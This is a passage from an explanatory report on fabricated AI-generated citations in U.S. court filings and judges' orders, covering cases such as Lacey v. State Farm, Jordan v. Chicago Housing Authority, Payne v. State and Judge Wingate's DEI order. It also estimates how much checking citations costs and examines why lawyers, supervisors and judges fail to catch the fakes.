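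Lawyers have reasons both to admit what they did and to play it down. Ars Technica found that many judges called a prompt, humble admission the simplest way to get a lighter penalty, and the court told Hersh that more candour would probably have helped her. But federal judges in New York must find bad faith before they punish a lawyer on their own initiative, so a lawyer there is better off describing the error as haste or confusion. In a New York state appeal, the defence first called six non-existent cases citation or formatting errors. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Defense Counsel Estimated That 90% of the Citations He Used Were Accurate* (2026) reports that the defence lawyer later gave that estimate.

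Admissions that made a lawyer look worse are more believable. Wilkins gained nothing by revealing that his clerk had warned him, and Feldman's admission that he did not check his brief helped prove the case against him. A non-existent case in a brief also shows that nobody looked it up, or that somebody did and ignored the result. So these records are good evidence that lawyers skipped the check, but much weaker evidence of why they skipped it.

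### What does it cost to check 40 citations?

Lack of time is the only explanation we can test with arithmetic. Suppose a lawyer saves 12 hours by using AI to draft a brief with 40 citations. The times in this table are invented, but they are plausible for someone with access to the decisions.

| Check | Time per citation | Time for 40 citations | Share of the 12 hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the case and compare its name, court and year | 1 minute | 40 minutes | 6% |
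| Find each quotation and pincite in the text | 5 minutes | 3 hours 20 minutes | 28% |
| Read the whole decision | 30 minutes | 20 hours | 167% |

Looking up citations takes little time even if some searches fail. CourtListener lacked about one in ten of the citations in the Princeton briefs. If four of the 40 lookups failed and each took another 15 minutes to resolve, the total would be 1 hour 40 minutes, or 14% of the time saved. At one minute each, Feldman could have looked up all 60 of his cases in an hour. Lack of time is a poor excuse for citing a case that does not exist, except perhaps minutes before a deadline.

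Reading all 40 decisions in full would take more than the 12 hours saved if the average decision took more than 18 minutes. A lawyer could instead look up all 40, read the ten most important in full, and check only quotations and pincites in the other 30. That would take 8 hours 10 minutes, leaving 3 hours 50 minutes of the saving.

### Can checking cancel out the saving?

In *The Verification-Value Paradox*, Joshua Yuvaraj (2025), a law lecturer at the University of Auckland, argues that any gain in efficiency from AI brings a correspondingly greater need to check its output by hand, so its net value to lawyers is often negligible. He reasons that AI systems have no reliable connection to reality and do not show how they reach an answer, so a lawyer can't tell from the output which parts are false. He also argues that lawyers' duties to the court are too important for them to accept that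 risk. According to LLRX's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii*, Yuvaraj thinks automated checking doesn't remove the need to check by hand, because the checking software may have the same flaws.

Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a legal practitioner's reply, objects that Yuvaraj has no new empirical evidence and that AI's benefit depends on the task, so lawyers can use it for the parts of a case where it helps even if it is bad at research. Yuvaraj himself calls his claim a hypothesis in the University of Auckland's *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025).

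Looking up a citation takes little effort, which is a good reply to Yuvaraj's argument for fabricated citations. A lookup would have exposed all 14 of Feldman's invented cases, but none of the seven false quotations in *Brooks*, because the brief attributed them to real decisions. In the LawDistrict analysis of Charlotin's data, about half of the errors were fabricated citations. Someone has to open the decisions to catch the rest, and Yuvaraj's argument is much stronger for those errors.

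Even then, whether checking cancels out the 12 hours saved depends on how the lawyer saved them. A lawyer who drafts by hand also has to read the cases, so if AI saved 12 hours of searching and writing, the lawyer is still 12 hours ahead after doing the 20 hours of reading. If the lawyer saved the 12 hours by not reading the cases, the saving was never legitimate, because Rule 11 already required the reading. Checking therefore reduces the saving only by the time gained from skipping required work and the time spent on any extra work that AI creates, such as replacing bad citations.

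As drafting gets faster, busy lawyers find it harder to justify reading the cited cases. If AI-assisted drafting takes eight hours and reading takes 20, reading is 71% of the work. If drafting falls to one hour, reading is 95%. The 2026 paper *Some Simple Economics of AGI* describes this as a general problem. It models what happens as automation gets cheaper and expert checking gets more expensive, and predicts that people will increasingly use output that nobody has verified.

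*Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) claims the opposite about law, that lawyers now check AI-generated briefs because sanctions, malpractice claims and damage to their reputations cost more than checking. A rough calculation shows when this would be true. At $575 an hour, the rate Failla approved for MacMull, a 40-minute lookup costs about $380 and 20 hours of reading costs $11,500. If 39% of unchecked briefs contain a fabrication, as in the earlier estimate for the best GPT-4o model, and courts catch one in ten of these, an unchecked brief has about a 4% chance of getting its author into trouble.

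With a fine of $2,500, as in *Jimenez-Fogarty*, the expected penalty is about $100, which is less than the cost of the lookup. With a loss of $40,000, roughly what Feldman had to pay, the expected penalty is about $1,560, which is enough to justify the lookup but far too little to justify reading every case. A lawyer who thought only about money would therefore often stop after confirming that the cases exist. Harm to the lawyer's reputation and the risk of losing a client would raise the expected penalty, and a client who pays by the hour may bear some of the cost of checking.

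These incentives may explain why lawyers do not read every decision, but they do not explain Feldman's conduct well. After the judge's warning, he was much more likely to be caught and faced a much larger penalty, and confirming the *Himmelstein* citation would have taken him about a minute. For lawyers who had received no warning, a simpler explanation is that they did not expect to find anything wrong. Even a one-minute lookup seems like a waste of time to someone who believes the software has already searched for the case.

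## Why do co-counsel, supervisors and opponents miss the same fake case?

Several people usually read a brief before a judge rules on it, and any of them could look up a citation in about a minute. The drafter's colleagues miss fake cases mainly because they assume someone else has checked. Opponents have no reason to trust the brief, but they often don't have time to open every case it cites, or don't need to. The records of four American cases show who read each filing and what they assumed.

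### Lacey v. State Farm

Jacquelyn Lacey sued her insurer, State Farm, over its handling of a claim. State Farm withheld internal documents, saying they were confidential legal communications. The court appointed a retired judge, Michael Wilner, as special master to handle this part of the case on its behalf. In April 2025 he gave both sides a week to file short briefs.

Lacey had lawyers at two firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates. Their sworn statements, filed with Wilner's sanctions order at the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025), show how the brief passed from one lawyer to the next.

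Trent Copeland, an Ellis George partner and the most senior lawyer on the team, was preparing for a trial set to start the day the brief was due. He used CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI tool and Google's Gemini to put together an outline with case citations, then emailed it to the others without mentioning the tools.

An associate at K&L Gates wrote the brief from this outline. He verified the cases he had found himself on Westlaw, but not Copeland's. He had once worked at Copeland's firm and believed that the outline's sources were "already cite checked". A K&L Gates partner read the draft on a Saturday morning, sent general comments, and "presumed, but did not specifically confirm" that someone would check the citations before filing. Copeland's firm then finalised the brief. Copeland, whose outline the associate had trusted, also assumed that someone had checked it.

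K&L Gates blocked AI research tools for lawyers without special training, and neither of its lawyers on the brief had access. These rules didn't help because the AI-generated citations arrived in an email that looked like a colleague's notes.

About nine of the brief's 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cases did not exist. State Farm's lawyers could not have warned Wilner before he read the brief, because both sides filed at the same time. Wilner wrote that he was "persuaded (or at least intrigued)" by the authorities and looked them up to learn more. He could not find "Booth v. Allstate" or a long quotation that the brief attributed to a real decision, *National Steel Products*. He emailed the lawyers that afternoon.

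Two hours later they filed a new version that fixed those two citations and left the other errors in place. The associate had checked only the replacements. The K&L Gates partner thought the problem was probably limited to what Wilner had noticed and caused by formatting trouble. But Wilner's email had not mentioned "Davis v. City of Santa Ana", which does not exist either. When Wilner ordered a full explanation the next day, all three lawyers checked every citation, found the errors and reported them within three days.

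Wilner rejected the brief, denied Lacey the documents she wanted and ordered the two firms to pay $31,100. He wrote that he had almost included the fake authorities in an order.

### Jordan v. Chicago Housing Authority

In January 2025 an Illinois jury awarded $24 million against the Chicago Housing Authority after two children suffered brain damage from lead paint in their apartment. The authority's lawyers, at the 440-lawyer firm Goldberg Segalla, challenged the verdict in a motion filed on 17 March. They argued that the jury should have heard about other sources of lead, and they cited "Mack v. Anderson", a case that does not exist, in which "the Supreme Court" had supposedly allowed such evidence.

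In *Jordan v. Chicago Housing Authority* (2025), the Circuit Court of Cook County describes how the fake case went undetected. Danielle Malaty, a partner, had used ChatGPT for research and drafting. She said she knew it could hallucinate but not that it could invent case names and publication details. She sent her drafts to another partner and expected them to pass through "several layers of review".

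Larry Mason, the lead trial lawyer, asked a co-head of the firm's appellate group to run the team that wrote the motion, and he relied on that lawyer's expertise. Mason gave the finished draft "a final look-through" for typing errors and mistakes about the trial. He told the judge that nobody, himself included, expected him to "cite check over 58 cases". The client's representatives also read the draft. Mason's assistant then filed it with his electronic signature.

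Looking up 58 cases takes about an hour, which is not much when $24 million is at stake. The citation for "Mack" contained an error a reader could have noticed without looking it up. The motion presented the case as a Supreme Court decision, but "441 Ill. App. 3d 819, 831 (3rd Dist. 2021)" is in the format for a lower appeals court. Mason also had a strong reason to read a helpful Supreme Court decision, since he had repeatedly lost this argument at trial. He said he had avoided that line of cases for the same reason: "I kept losing that one".

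The firm's written AI policy may have made Mason less careful by leading him to assume that nobody had used AI. He said that because the firm prohibited AI, he had no reason to suspect a fake case. But the firm had required prior approval for AI since 2023, and five days before the filing it changed the rule to require careful review of AI output. Malaty had also written about the risks of unverified AI content.

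The opposing lawyers reported on 20 May that "Mack" seemed to be "invented out of thin-air". Goldberg Segalla apologised and said that an "exhaustive investigation" had traced the citation to one lawyer. Mason told the judge three times that the problem was a single case. The opposing lawyers then looked further and found 14 places where the motion misstated real decisions. For example, it said the court in *Barry v. Owens-Corning* had approved a cut in damages, when the court had refused to cut them.

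They also found a second non-existent case, "First Chicago Bank v. Brandwein", in the firm's February request for more time. The judge had granted the extension, and the opponents did not report the fake until late July. Lawyers have little reason to look up the citations in such a routine request.

Judge Thomas Cushing ordered the firm to pay $49,500 and Mason to pay $10,000, according to ABA Journal's *Lawyer, law firm sanctioned for citing fake case in lead poisoning lawsuit*. The opponents may not have fully checked their own work either. HeplerBroom's *Fake Law, Real Trouble*, a law firm's account of the case, says the opponents' motion for sanctions included a quotation about candour that ChatGPT had invented.

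### Withers v. City of Aberdeen

Tom Withers, a Louisiana lawyer, sued the city of Aberdeen, Mississippi, over legal fees. The main lawyer on each side came from out of state and needed a Mississippi lawyer as a sponsor, as FindLaw explains. All four signed their side's filings.

In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi wrote that three filings from late 2025 cited six non-existent cases, four in the city's briefs and two in Withers's. Both out-of-state lawyers admitted using AI without verifying the results. The local lawyers had not reviewed the filings that carried their signatures and did not know their colleagues had used AI.

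The two sides also failed to catch each other's fakes. Withers's lawyers opposed the city's request for judgment without a trial but did not notice that it relied on the non-existent "Miller v. City of Greenville". All four lawyers first learned about the fake cases from the court's order to show cause. AI drafting may help explain this, because a lawyer who writes a response without AI usually needs to read the cases the other side cites. One of Withers's lawyers had used a program called First Drafts to write her response.

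In June 2026 Judge Sharion Aycock removed all four lawyers from the case and barred two of them from her district's courts for two years, according to Mississippi Free Press' *AI Hallucinations Prompt Mississippi Judge to Boot All Lawyers From Case* (2026). Law360's *All Attys In Miss. Suit DQd For Back-To-Back-To-Back AI Flubs* reports that she fined the lawyers who drafted the filings $2,500 and $3,500, and each local lawyer $1,000. Aycock called the case a prime example of the risk of "serving as a rubberstamp".

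Another court was more lenient towards a local lawyer. Keckley (2026) reports that a Delaware judge found three lawyers at fault for fake authorities but fined only two. The third, the local counsel, said he had received the brief at the last minute, but he took responsibility for its errors.

### Noland v. Land of the Free

Sylvia Noland sued the owners of two Los Angeles properties over unpaid wages and commissions, lost without a trial, and appealed. In *Noland v. Land of the Free, L.P.* (2025), the California Court of Appeal found that 21 of the 23 case quotations in her lawyer's opening brief were invented. Most of the cases were real, so looking up the citations alone would not have exposed the problem. One quotation, about repeated requests for judgment without a trial, was attributed to *Schimmel v. Levin*, which never mentions such requests.

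The defendants' lawyers did not tell the court about any of this when they answered Noland's arguments, and they seem to have learned of it only from the court's order to show cause. They may not have needed to read her cases closely. Her main argument was that the trial judge could not consider a second motion for summary judgment, and the California Supreme Court had already rejected that view in *Le Francois v. Goel*. A lawyer can defeat an argument like this by citing one binding decision, without reading the other side's weaker cases.

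The court fined Noland's lawyer $10,000 but refused to make him pay the defendants' legal fees. LawSites' *A New Wrinkle in AI Hallucination Cases* (2025) attributes this refusal to the defence lawyers' failure to detect or report the fakes, and suggests the decision may be the first to touch on whether lawyers have a duty to do so. WisBlawg (2025), a law library's blog, also highlights the refusal as the case's unexpected twist.

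This reading slightly overstates the decision. The court also denied the defendants their fees because they had not submitted a sworn statement of them, and it did not say that lawyers must check their opponents' citations. LawSites also writes that the court refused them costs, but the opinion awards them the ordinary costs of the appeal. Still, the decision gives lawyers a financial reason to check. In *Flycatcher*, Joel MacMull reported the fake cases, and the judge ordered Feldman to pay for MacMull's work.

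### When do extra readers help?

Suppose each reader misses half of all fake cases. If three readers check independently, only one fake in eight gets past all of them (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). If the second and third rely entirely on the first, half of the fakes get through.

Real teams are probably somewhere in between. As an example with invented numbers, suppose nobody checks 40% of briefs because each reader assumes another has. For the other 60%, each reader checks independently and misses one fake in six. Each reader still misses half of the fakes overall (0.4 + 0.6 × 1/6), but a team of three misses about 40%.

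| How the readers work | Missed by one reader | Missed by all three | Missed by all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each checks independently | 50% | 12.5% | 6.3% |
| Nobody checks 40% of the briefs | 50% | 40.3% | 40.0% |
| Everyone relies on the first reader | 50% | 50% | 50% |

In the middle row, a fourth reader makes almost no difference. Naming one person who has to open every cited case would help much more, because it would reduce the share of briefs that nobody checks.

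Adding readers can let more fakes through if everyone then checks less carefully. A lawyer who knows that nobody else will check might miss 20% of fakes. If three lawyers share the job and each misses 70%, about 34% of fakes will get past all three, even if they check independently.

Readers can also make the same mistake independently. If they all judge a citation by whether it sounds right, a plausible fake will fool most of them. Wilner noted that the invented material in *Lacey* was not far from the actual law, so a second lawyer with the same training had little reason to doubt it. Opening the case helps more than experience in catching such a fake.

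However, reliance on colleagues can't explain most fake citations. About half of the practices in Pfefferkorn's sample had only one lawyer, who had no colleague at the firm to rely on. Her 114 cases involved 129 practices, so at most 15 cases (13%) involved more than one practice. Reliance explains only why other readers fail to catch the drafter's mistake.

### Who catches the fakes?

Opponents and courts both catch fabricated citations, but there are no good figures on how many each finds. Pfefferkorn included cases that either had identified, but gave no separate totals. Opponents flagged the fabrications in *Mata* and *Jordan*, and a co-defendant's lawyer did so in *Flycatcher*. Courts found them in *Park*, *Farris*, *Brooks*, *Lacey*, *Withers*, *Noland* and the Delaware case. These are prominent cases rather than a random sample, so the seven-to-three split is not an estimate of the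 true one.

Opponents probably catch fake cases more often than court decisions show, because a lawyer who finds one can first ask the other side to withdraw the brief, as MacMull did.

When colleagues catch a fake citation before filing, the mistake is even less likely to become public. The law clerk's discovery in *Brooks* became public only because Wilkins then filed a bad correction. Wilner's order also mentions *United States v. Cohen*, a 2024 case in which a defence lawyer told the court that she had been "unable to verify" citations in a colleague's brief. Court records therefore can't show that review by colleagues usually fails.

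Opponents and judges are most likely to look up a case that could decide the dispute. Wilner searched for authorities that seemed to support Lacey strongly, and the opponents in *Jordan* searched for a case on the central issue of the trial. Both were slower to find the less important fakes, so a colleague who reads the draft before filing can't count on opponents or judges to catch those.

A colleague who lacks time for a full cite-check can still check a few citations at random. In *Lacey*, about nine of the 27 citations were wrong, so fully checking three random ones would have given a 72% chance of finding at least one error. Some of those errors were only wrong page numbers, which a hurried reader might have corrected without looking further. The final version of the *Lacey* brief shows that fixing only the errors someone happens to find is not enough, so finding one is a reason to check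 every other citation.

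## How do fabricated citations get into judges' own orders?

Michael Wilner, the special master in *Lacey*, almost put fake authorities into an order, and other judges have done so. Sometimes the judge signs an order that one side's lawyer drafted with AI. In other cases, someone in the judge's chambers (the judge's office, which usually includes law clerks and sometimes student interns) uses AI on the draft.

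### Why lawyers write orders for judges

A proposed order is a draft ruling that one party's lawyer writes for the judge to sign or adapt. Often the judge decides who wins and then asks the winning side to write up the decision. That side's lawyer has already researched the law and knows the file, and can draft the order faster than the judge could. The time saved matters a lot in busy courts where judges have little help from clerks.

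Letting one side's lawyer draft a judge's order is harmless when the order just sets a hearing date. It is riskier when the order rules on a disputed legal question, because the lawyer is paid to make that side's argument look strong. The judge is supposed to edit the draft, and the losing side can object to it, but neither safeguard catches a fabricated citation if everyone assumes the citations are real.

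### Shahid v. Esaam

Sufyan Esaam filed for divorce in Georgia in April 2022. He notified his wife, Nimat Shahid, only "by publication", meaning he published a notice instead of having the papers delivered to her. The court granted the divorce in July. Shahid had moved to Texas after the couple separated, and in October 2023 she asked the court to reopen the case, arguing that Esaam had not tried hard enough to find her. The trial court refused.

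In *Shahid v. Esaam*, the Georgia Court of Appeals overturned a trial court order that cited two nonexistent cases (Watkins, 2025). The order had refused a request from Shahid, and Esaam's lawyer, Diana Lynch, appears to have written it. Lynch had cited the same two cases in her response to Shahid's request, along with five others that don't seem to exist either. The trial judge could have discovered the problem by looking up any case in Lynch's response.

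On appeal, Shahid pointed out the two fake cases. Lynch ignored the point and filed a brief with 15 case citations, seven to fictitious cases and four to real cases that had nothing to do with her argument. She cited one of the fictitious cases to support a request for legal fees. The appeal court imposed a $2,500 penalty on her, the most its rules allow, and ordered a new hearing. It made no finding about "who (or what)" had put the fake cases into the order, and said it could only speculate that AI had written Lynch's brief.

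Shahid's appeal might have failed if the order had not cited fake cases. She had not provided a transcript of the hearing. Georgia's appeal courts normally can't review a trial judge's findings on the evidence without one, because they presume that the judge followed the law. The court held that the two non-existent cases rebutted this presumption. If Shahid had not looked them up, she might well have lost. Once a judge relies on a fake case in a signed order, the case is no longer only one side's claim, and an appeal court starts by presuming that the ruling is sound.

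In a post that Currier reproduces on an ethics blog, the legal news site Above the Law called it a matter of time before a "busy or apathetic judge" signed an order containing fabricated citations. The site had expected the victim to be someone without a lawyer who did not know enough to object.

### Payne v. State

Less than three months after the *Shahid* decision, another Georgia trial court issued an order with fake citations. Hannah Payne had asked for a new trial after being sentenced to life plus 13 years for murdering and falsely imprisoning Kenneth Herring and for a firearm offence. Deborah Leslie, an assistant district attorney in Clayton County, opposed the request and prepared most of the order denying it, which the court issued on 12 September 2025.

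Payne appealed to the Supreme Court of Georgia. The court's opinion, *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State* (Land, 2026), reports that the justices had to spend significant time and resources finding out what had gone wrong. At the hearing, they asked Leslie whether the false citations had been in the version of the order she gave the trial court. "No, your honor, I do not believe so," she answered, adding that the order "was revised". The justices pointed out that her own brief against a new trial cited the same cases. Leslie offered to explain in writing, and on 20 March 2026 the court ordered her to account for nine citations in the trial court's order that either did not exist or did not support the point made.

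A week later, Leslie acknowledged that she had used AI software to draft the State's briefs and the proposed order, and that nobody had independently verified the citations. She also listed 12 more bad citations from her trial court filings and withdrew nine authorities from her Supreme Court brief.

Even after the warning, Leslie's list was incomplete. The justices found that it left out *Hamm v. State*, a real case that did not support her argument. She had listed "Bryant v. State" as a case that did not support her point, but they found that it did not seem to exist. Both citations appear in the trial court's order, so it contained at least 11 bad citations.

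The opinion does not describe what the trial judge checked. If someone did revise Leslie's draft, as she said, the revision left at least 11 bad citations in place. Comparing the order with the State's brief would have been falsely reassuring, because Leslie had used AI for both and many of the same fake or irrelevant cases appeared in each. The judge could have checked the citations independently only by looking up the cases themselves.

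On 5 May 2026, the justices vacated the order denying Payne a new trial, without deciding whether Payne should get one. They told the trial court to issue a new order free of fictitious or misattributed citations, and prohibited lawyers for either side from preparing it.

The justices suspended Leslie from practising before their court for six months. To return, she must petition for reinstatement and complete 12 extra hours of training in subjects including ethics, brief writing and the use of AI. The justices noted that they have no rule against using AI responsibly, but that Leslie had broken existing rules by citing cases that did not exist or did not support her points.

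The court also admonished the district attorney's office, but two justices disagreed with this part. Justice LaGrua, joined by Justice Colvin, wrote that the elected District Attorney "must be able to trust and rely upon her staff". The District Attorney had already apologised, disciplined Leslie and promised new policies, and LaGrua considered that enough. The majority replied that it had admonished the office, not the District Attorney personally, because Leslie had filed the papers on the office's behalf.

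Fake citations get past supervisors who trust their staff, as happened with Larry Mason in *Jordan*. LaGrua is right that nobody can run a large office without that trust. But an office that only apologises afterwards, and gives nobody the job of checking papers before they go out, still has the problem.

The justices "strongly encourage" other trial judges to review proposed orders carefully, keeping in mind that a lawyer may have used AI to prepare them. They did not say that judges must look up every citation. Their instruction in Payne's own case was stricter, since it did not let either side draft the order.

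### Judge Wingate's restraining order

In April 2025 Mississippi passed House Bill 1193, which restricts diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programs in public schools and universities. Teachers, students, parents and organisations sued in June. On 20 July, Henry Wingate, a federal trial judge in Jackson, issued a temporary restraining order, an emergency measure that briefly blocked the law.

Arrington (2026), in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*, lists the false statements that appeals judges later identified in the order:

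- It named 11 plaintiffs who had never been part of the lawsuit, including the Mississippi Library Association.
- It named two defendants whom nobody had sued.
- It claimed, with no evidence in the record, that three universities had already cancelled DEI programs because of the law.
- It quoted four phrases from the law, including "critical race theory", that the law does not contain.
- It cited sworn declarations from four people who, in the appeals judges' words, "may not even exist".

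Most of these were false statements about the lawsuit, not about precedent. The state's lawyers knew who was suing and how the law was worded, so they could spot the errors without searching a legal database, and they reported them two days later.

On 23 July, Wingate removed the order from the docket (the court's public list of filings) and replaced it with a corrected version backdated to 20 July. A notice to the lawyers attributed the problem to "clerical errors referencing improper parties and factual allegations", according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. The state asked him to restore the original and explain what had happened. He refused on 1 August, and ABA Journal's headline quotes his reason: *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations, parties*. The original stayed available only because the state had attached a copy to its request.

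The corrected order still cited a fake case, "Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk", supposedly a 1974 federal appeals court decision. Mississippi Today searched for the case in July and reported that either it did not exist or the citation was wrong. The Volokh Conspiracy's *"Federal Judge's Order" "Lists Incorrect Parties"* (2025) repeated this on 30 July. In August, Wingate still incorporated the corrected order into a preliminary injunction that blocked parts of the law while the lawsuit continued.

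The appeals judges wrote that the fake case "was discovered" at their own hearing on 31 August 2026, 13 months after the newspaper had published it. The parties could recognise the other errors from memory, and those lasted two days, but someone had to look up the fake case, which remained through a formal correction, press coverage and a second ruling. Like the law firms in *Lacey*, Wingate's chambers seem to have fixed the errors that someone had pointed out without checking the rest.

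### How the Perplexity draft reached the docket

Wingate gave an explanation only after Chuck Grassley, the Iowa senator who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to him on 6 October 2025. Wingate (2025) replied that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, "strictly as a foundational drafting assistant" to synthesise public information from the docket. His chambers normally put every draft through several levels of review, including cite-checking software, but someone had docketed this one by mistake before it was reviewed.

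This account may explain the original order, but it doesn't explain the fake case in the corrected one. Wingate issued the replacement after a warning that the earlier text was unreliable, and he presented it as the court's considered version. His letter doesn't mention "Cousins" or say whether he had read the original order before it went out in his name, which is the most important question about his own part in the mistake.

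He defended the word "clerical" by saying he had meant a failure to confirm information, not errors in "core legal reasoning". He also said that a second law clerk now reviews every draft independently before it reaches him, and that staff now print each cited case from Westlaw and attach it to the final draft.

Printing the cases is a good safeguard against fabricated citations, because nobody can print a case that doesn't exist. It would have exposed "Cousins" but not the invented plaintiffs or declarations, which the second clerk would need to check against the court's own file. Printing the cases also doesn't ensure that anyone reads them.

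### The appeals court takes the case away

Mississippi appealed against the injunction to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that had fined Heather Hersh for false citations. News From The States reported that on 21 August the court told the lawyers to prepare to argue whether another judge should take over the case. MyJoyOnline reported in *US appeals court considers reassigning case from judge over AI use* that the judges wanted to discuss this "especially in light of the use of AI by the district court".

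At the hearing, Judge Jerry Smith asked whether the judges could be confident that the invented names and statements in Wingate's order didn't "infect his ultimate reasoning", according to Legal Tech Monitor's *Serious matter* (2026). This question challenges Wingate's defence, because deleting the false statements would not be enough to correct the order if they had influenced his decision. If they had not, it is unclear why the order included them.

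On 22 October 2026, in *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch*, the court vacated the injunction and ordered the chief judge of the district to assign the case to another judge. Smith called the proceedings before Wingate "a botch job, to say the least", as quoted in Hot Air's *Most Epic Benchslap Ever* (2026), a post on a partisan blog. He wrote that Wingate had "dug in his heels" by claiming that the fabrications did not affect his reasoning, without explaining why the order was still justified after he removed them.

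The court called reassignment an extraordinary power that it rarely uses, but found that the case met both of its tests for using it. Fabricated material was only one reason for the ruling. Smith also wrote that Wingate had misread Supreme Court precedent and manipulated the law, "apparently to satisfy a policy agenda". Fake citations alone might not have been enough for the court to take the case away from him.

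Only two of the three judges endorsed this criticism. Judge Kurt Engelhardt joined Smith's opinion, but Judge Catharina Haynes joined only its final paragraph, which vacates the injunction, sends the case back and orders the reassignment (Robinson, 2026, *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties*). In a three-sentence concurrence, she added that the next judge should look more fully at the law, and that teachers must remain free to teach students not to discriminate. Hot Air points out that she did not object to Smith's description of Wingate, although she did not adopt it either.

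The court did not decide whether the Mississippi law is constitutional. The Los Angeles Times' *Federal appeals court clears way for Mississippi schools to enforce DEI ban* (2026) reported that the plaintiffs had several weeks to ask for a rehearing. The blocked parts of the law would take effect seven days after that deadline passed or the court rejected their request.

### Judge Neals's withdrawn opinion

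Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, withdrew a ruling on the same day Wingate replaced his order, according to ABA Journal's *After second federal judge withdraws error-riddled ruling, litigants seek explanation*. Neals had issued the ruling on 30 June 2025 in a securities lawsuit called *In re CorMedix*. On 22 July, lawyers for the defendants wrote to him that the opinion attributed statements to the defendants that they had never made, quoted words from earlier decisions that did not contain them, and misstated the outcomes of cases, according to Grassley's (2025) letter to the judge.

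These errors took 22 days to come to light, compared with two days for the errors in Wingate's order. The parties in New Jersey could recognise a quotation falsely attributed to them, but they had to open the cited decisions to find the other errors.

Neals (2025) explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission and without telling anyone. His chambers and the intern's law school both prohibited generative AI for legal research and drafting, but his policy was unwritten. He has since put it in writing and strengthened his review process. In a footnote to his final opinion in the case, he acknowledged that he had mistakenly issued a preliminary draft but did not mention AI.

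Neals called the episode "unforeseeable", which is hard to accept because he had banned the software before the intern used it. His ban, like the AI restrictions at K&L Gates and Goldberg Segalla, failed because the AI-generated material arrived without a warning.

### How much do the judges' letters prove?

Grassley asked both judges whether they or their staff had used AI, and whether anyone had entered confidential information into it. Each said the staff member either had no access to such information or had not entered any. He also asked them to restore the original rulings to the docket, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges' Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*. Both declined, saying that they did not want anyone, including people without lawyers, to rely on a flawed ruling, and that the court clerk would keep a copy. A court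 can prevent such reliance by marking a ruling as withdrawn while keeping it public.

Wingate's letter, dated 21 October, and Neals's, dated 20 October, contain several nearly identical passages. Both judges say that the "standard practice in my chambers" is to review every draft several times, and each describes his ruling as a draft that "should have never been docketed". The judges, or people advising them, probably worked from a shared text. Both accounts could still be true, but they are not two separate pieces of evidence that the usual review works.

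Nobody outside the chambers appears to have tested the explanations. According to Robinson, the Fifth Circuit relied on Wingate's own account of what caused the errors in *Jackson Federation*. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Admit to Using AI After Made-Up Rulings Called Out* (2025) noted that the admissions raised questions about how closely the two judges examine documents issued under their names. Blaming a clerk or an intern doesn't answer those questions, since the judge is the last person who can stop an order.

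Grassley published the letters and praised the judges for admitting their mistakes, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use*. He still asked the judiciary for firmer rules, and in a later speech he warned that Congress would step in if the courts did not fix the problem.

### Guidance for the federal courts

The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, which supports the federal judiciary, had already set up a task force on AI. On 31 July 2025, eight days after the two judges withdrew their rulings, it sent interim guidance to all federal judges and their staff. Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) summarised the guidance for Grassley:

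- Judges should not delegate core functions, such as deciding cases, to AI.
- Anyone who uses AI on a novel legal question should be extremely cautious.
- Users should independently verify everything the software produces.
- Judges and staff remain accountable for work done with AI.
- They should consider whether to disclose that they used it.
- Courts should consider defining which tasks staff may use approved AI tools for.

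Following the advice to verify would have prevented most of the errors in both rulings. But the office describes the document as suggestions and "temporary guideposts", and the document leaves disclosure to the judge. It came out after the original rulings but before Wingate's August injunction, which still incorporated the order with the fake case.

The guidance also gives judges little help with proposed orders from lawyers. A judge who never uses a chatbot can sign an AI-drafted order without knowing it, as may have happened in *Payne*. The Georgia justices addressed this by asking trial courts to assume that a lawyer might have used AI. This is safer than relying on disclosure, since neither Neals's intern nor the lawyers in many of the earlier cases told their colleagues they had used AI.

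### Do judges face the same consequences as lawyers?

| Case | Consequence for the lawyer or staff member | Consequence for the trial judge |
|---|---|---|
| *Shahid* | $2,500 penalty | The trial court must hold a new hearing |
| *Payne* | Six-month suspension from the state's highest court, and extra training | The trial court must issue a new order |
| *Jackson Federation* | "Appropriate action" against the law clerk; Wingate gave no details | Another judge takes over the case |
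| *CorMedix* | "Appropriate action" against the intern; Neals gave no details | Neals withdrew the opinion and later issued a new one |

The appeal courts in *Shahid* and *Payne* penalised the lawyers but not the trial judges. In *Jackson Federation*, the Fifth Circuit imposed no sanctions, though it removed Wingate from one lawsuit. By contrast, the judge in *Withers*, also in Mississippi, fined the lawyers she removed and barred two of them from her district's courts.

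In a speech that the Senate Judiciary Committee published as *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*, Grassley complained that some judges seem to think "accountability runs only one way". He argued that lawyers can't blame a paralegal for a bad brief, and that judges put their names on orders just as lawyers do on filings. The comparison is fair on responsibility for checking. Wingate wrote that it is his job to ensure the accuracy of the cases he cites.

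There are reasons to penalize lawyers and judges differently. Rule 11 does not bind judges. An appeal court's job is to correct the ruling, and if it could also fine the judge for mistakes, trial judges might decide cases in ways that protect themselves. Separate bodies handle judicial discipline. In *Payne*, the Georgia justices noted that their decision did not affect any proceedings by the State Bar or by the Judicial Qualifications Commission, which investigates complaints against the state's judges.

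However, correcting a ruling does little for the people it affected. Shahid received a judgment for Lynch's $2,500 penalty, but Payne must wait for another order, and the Mississippi plaintiffs lost an injunction and must start again before a new judge. None of them can recover the cost of a judge's failure to check, whereas Avianca and Joel MacMull's client could at least ask a court to make the other side's lawyers pay.

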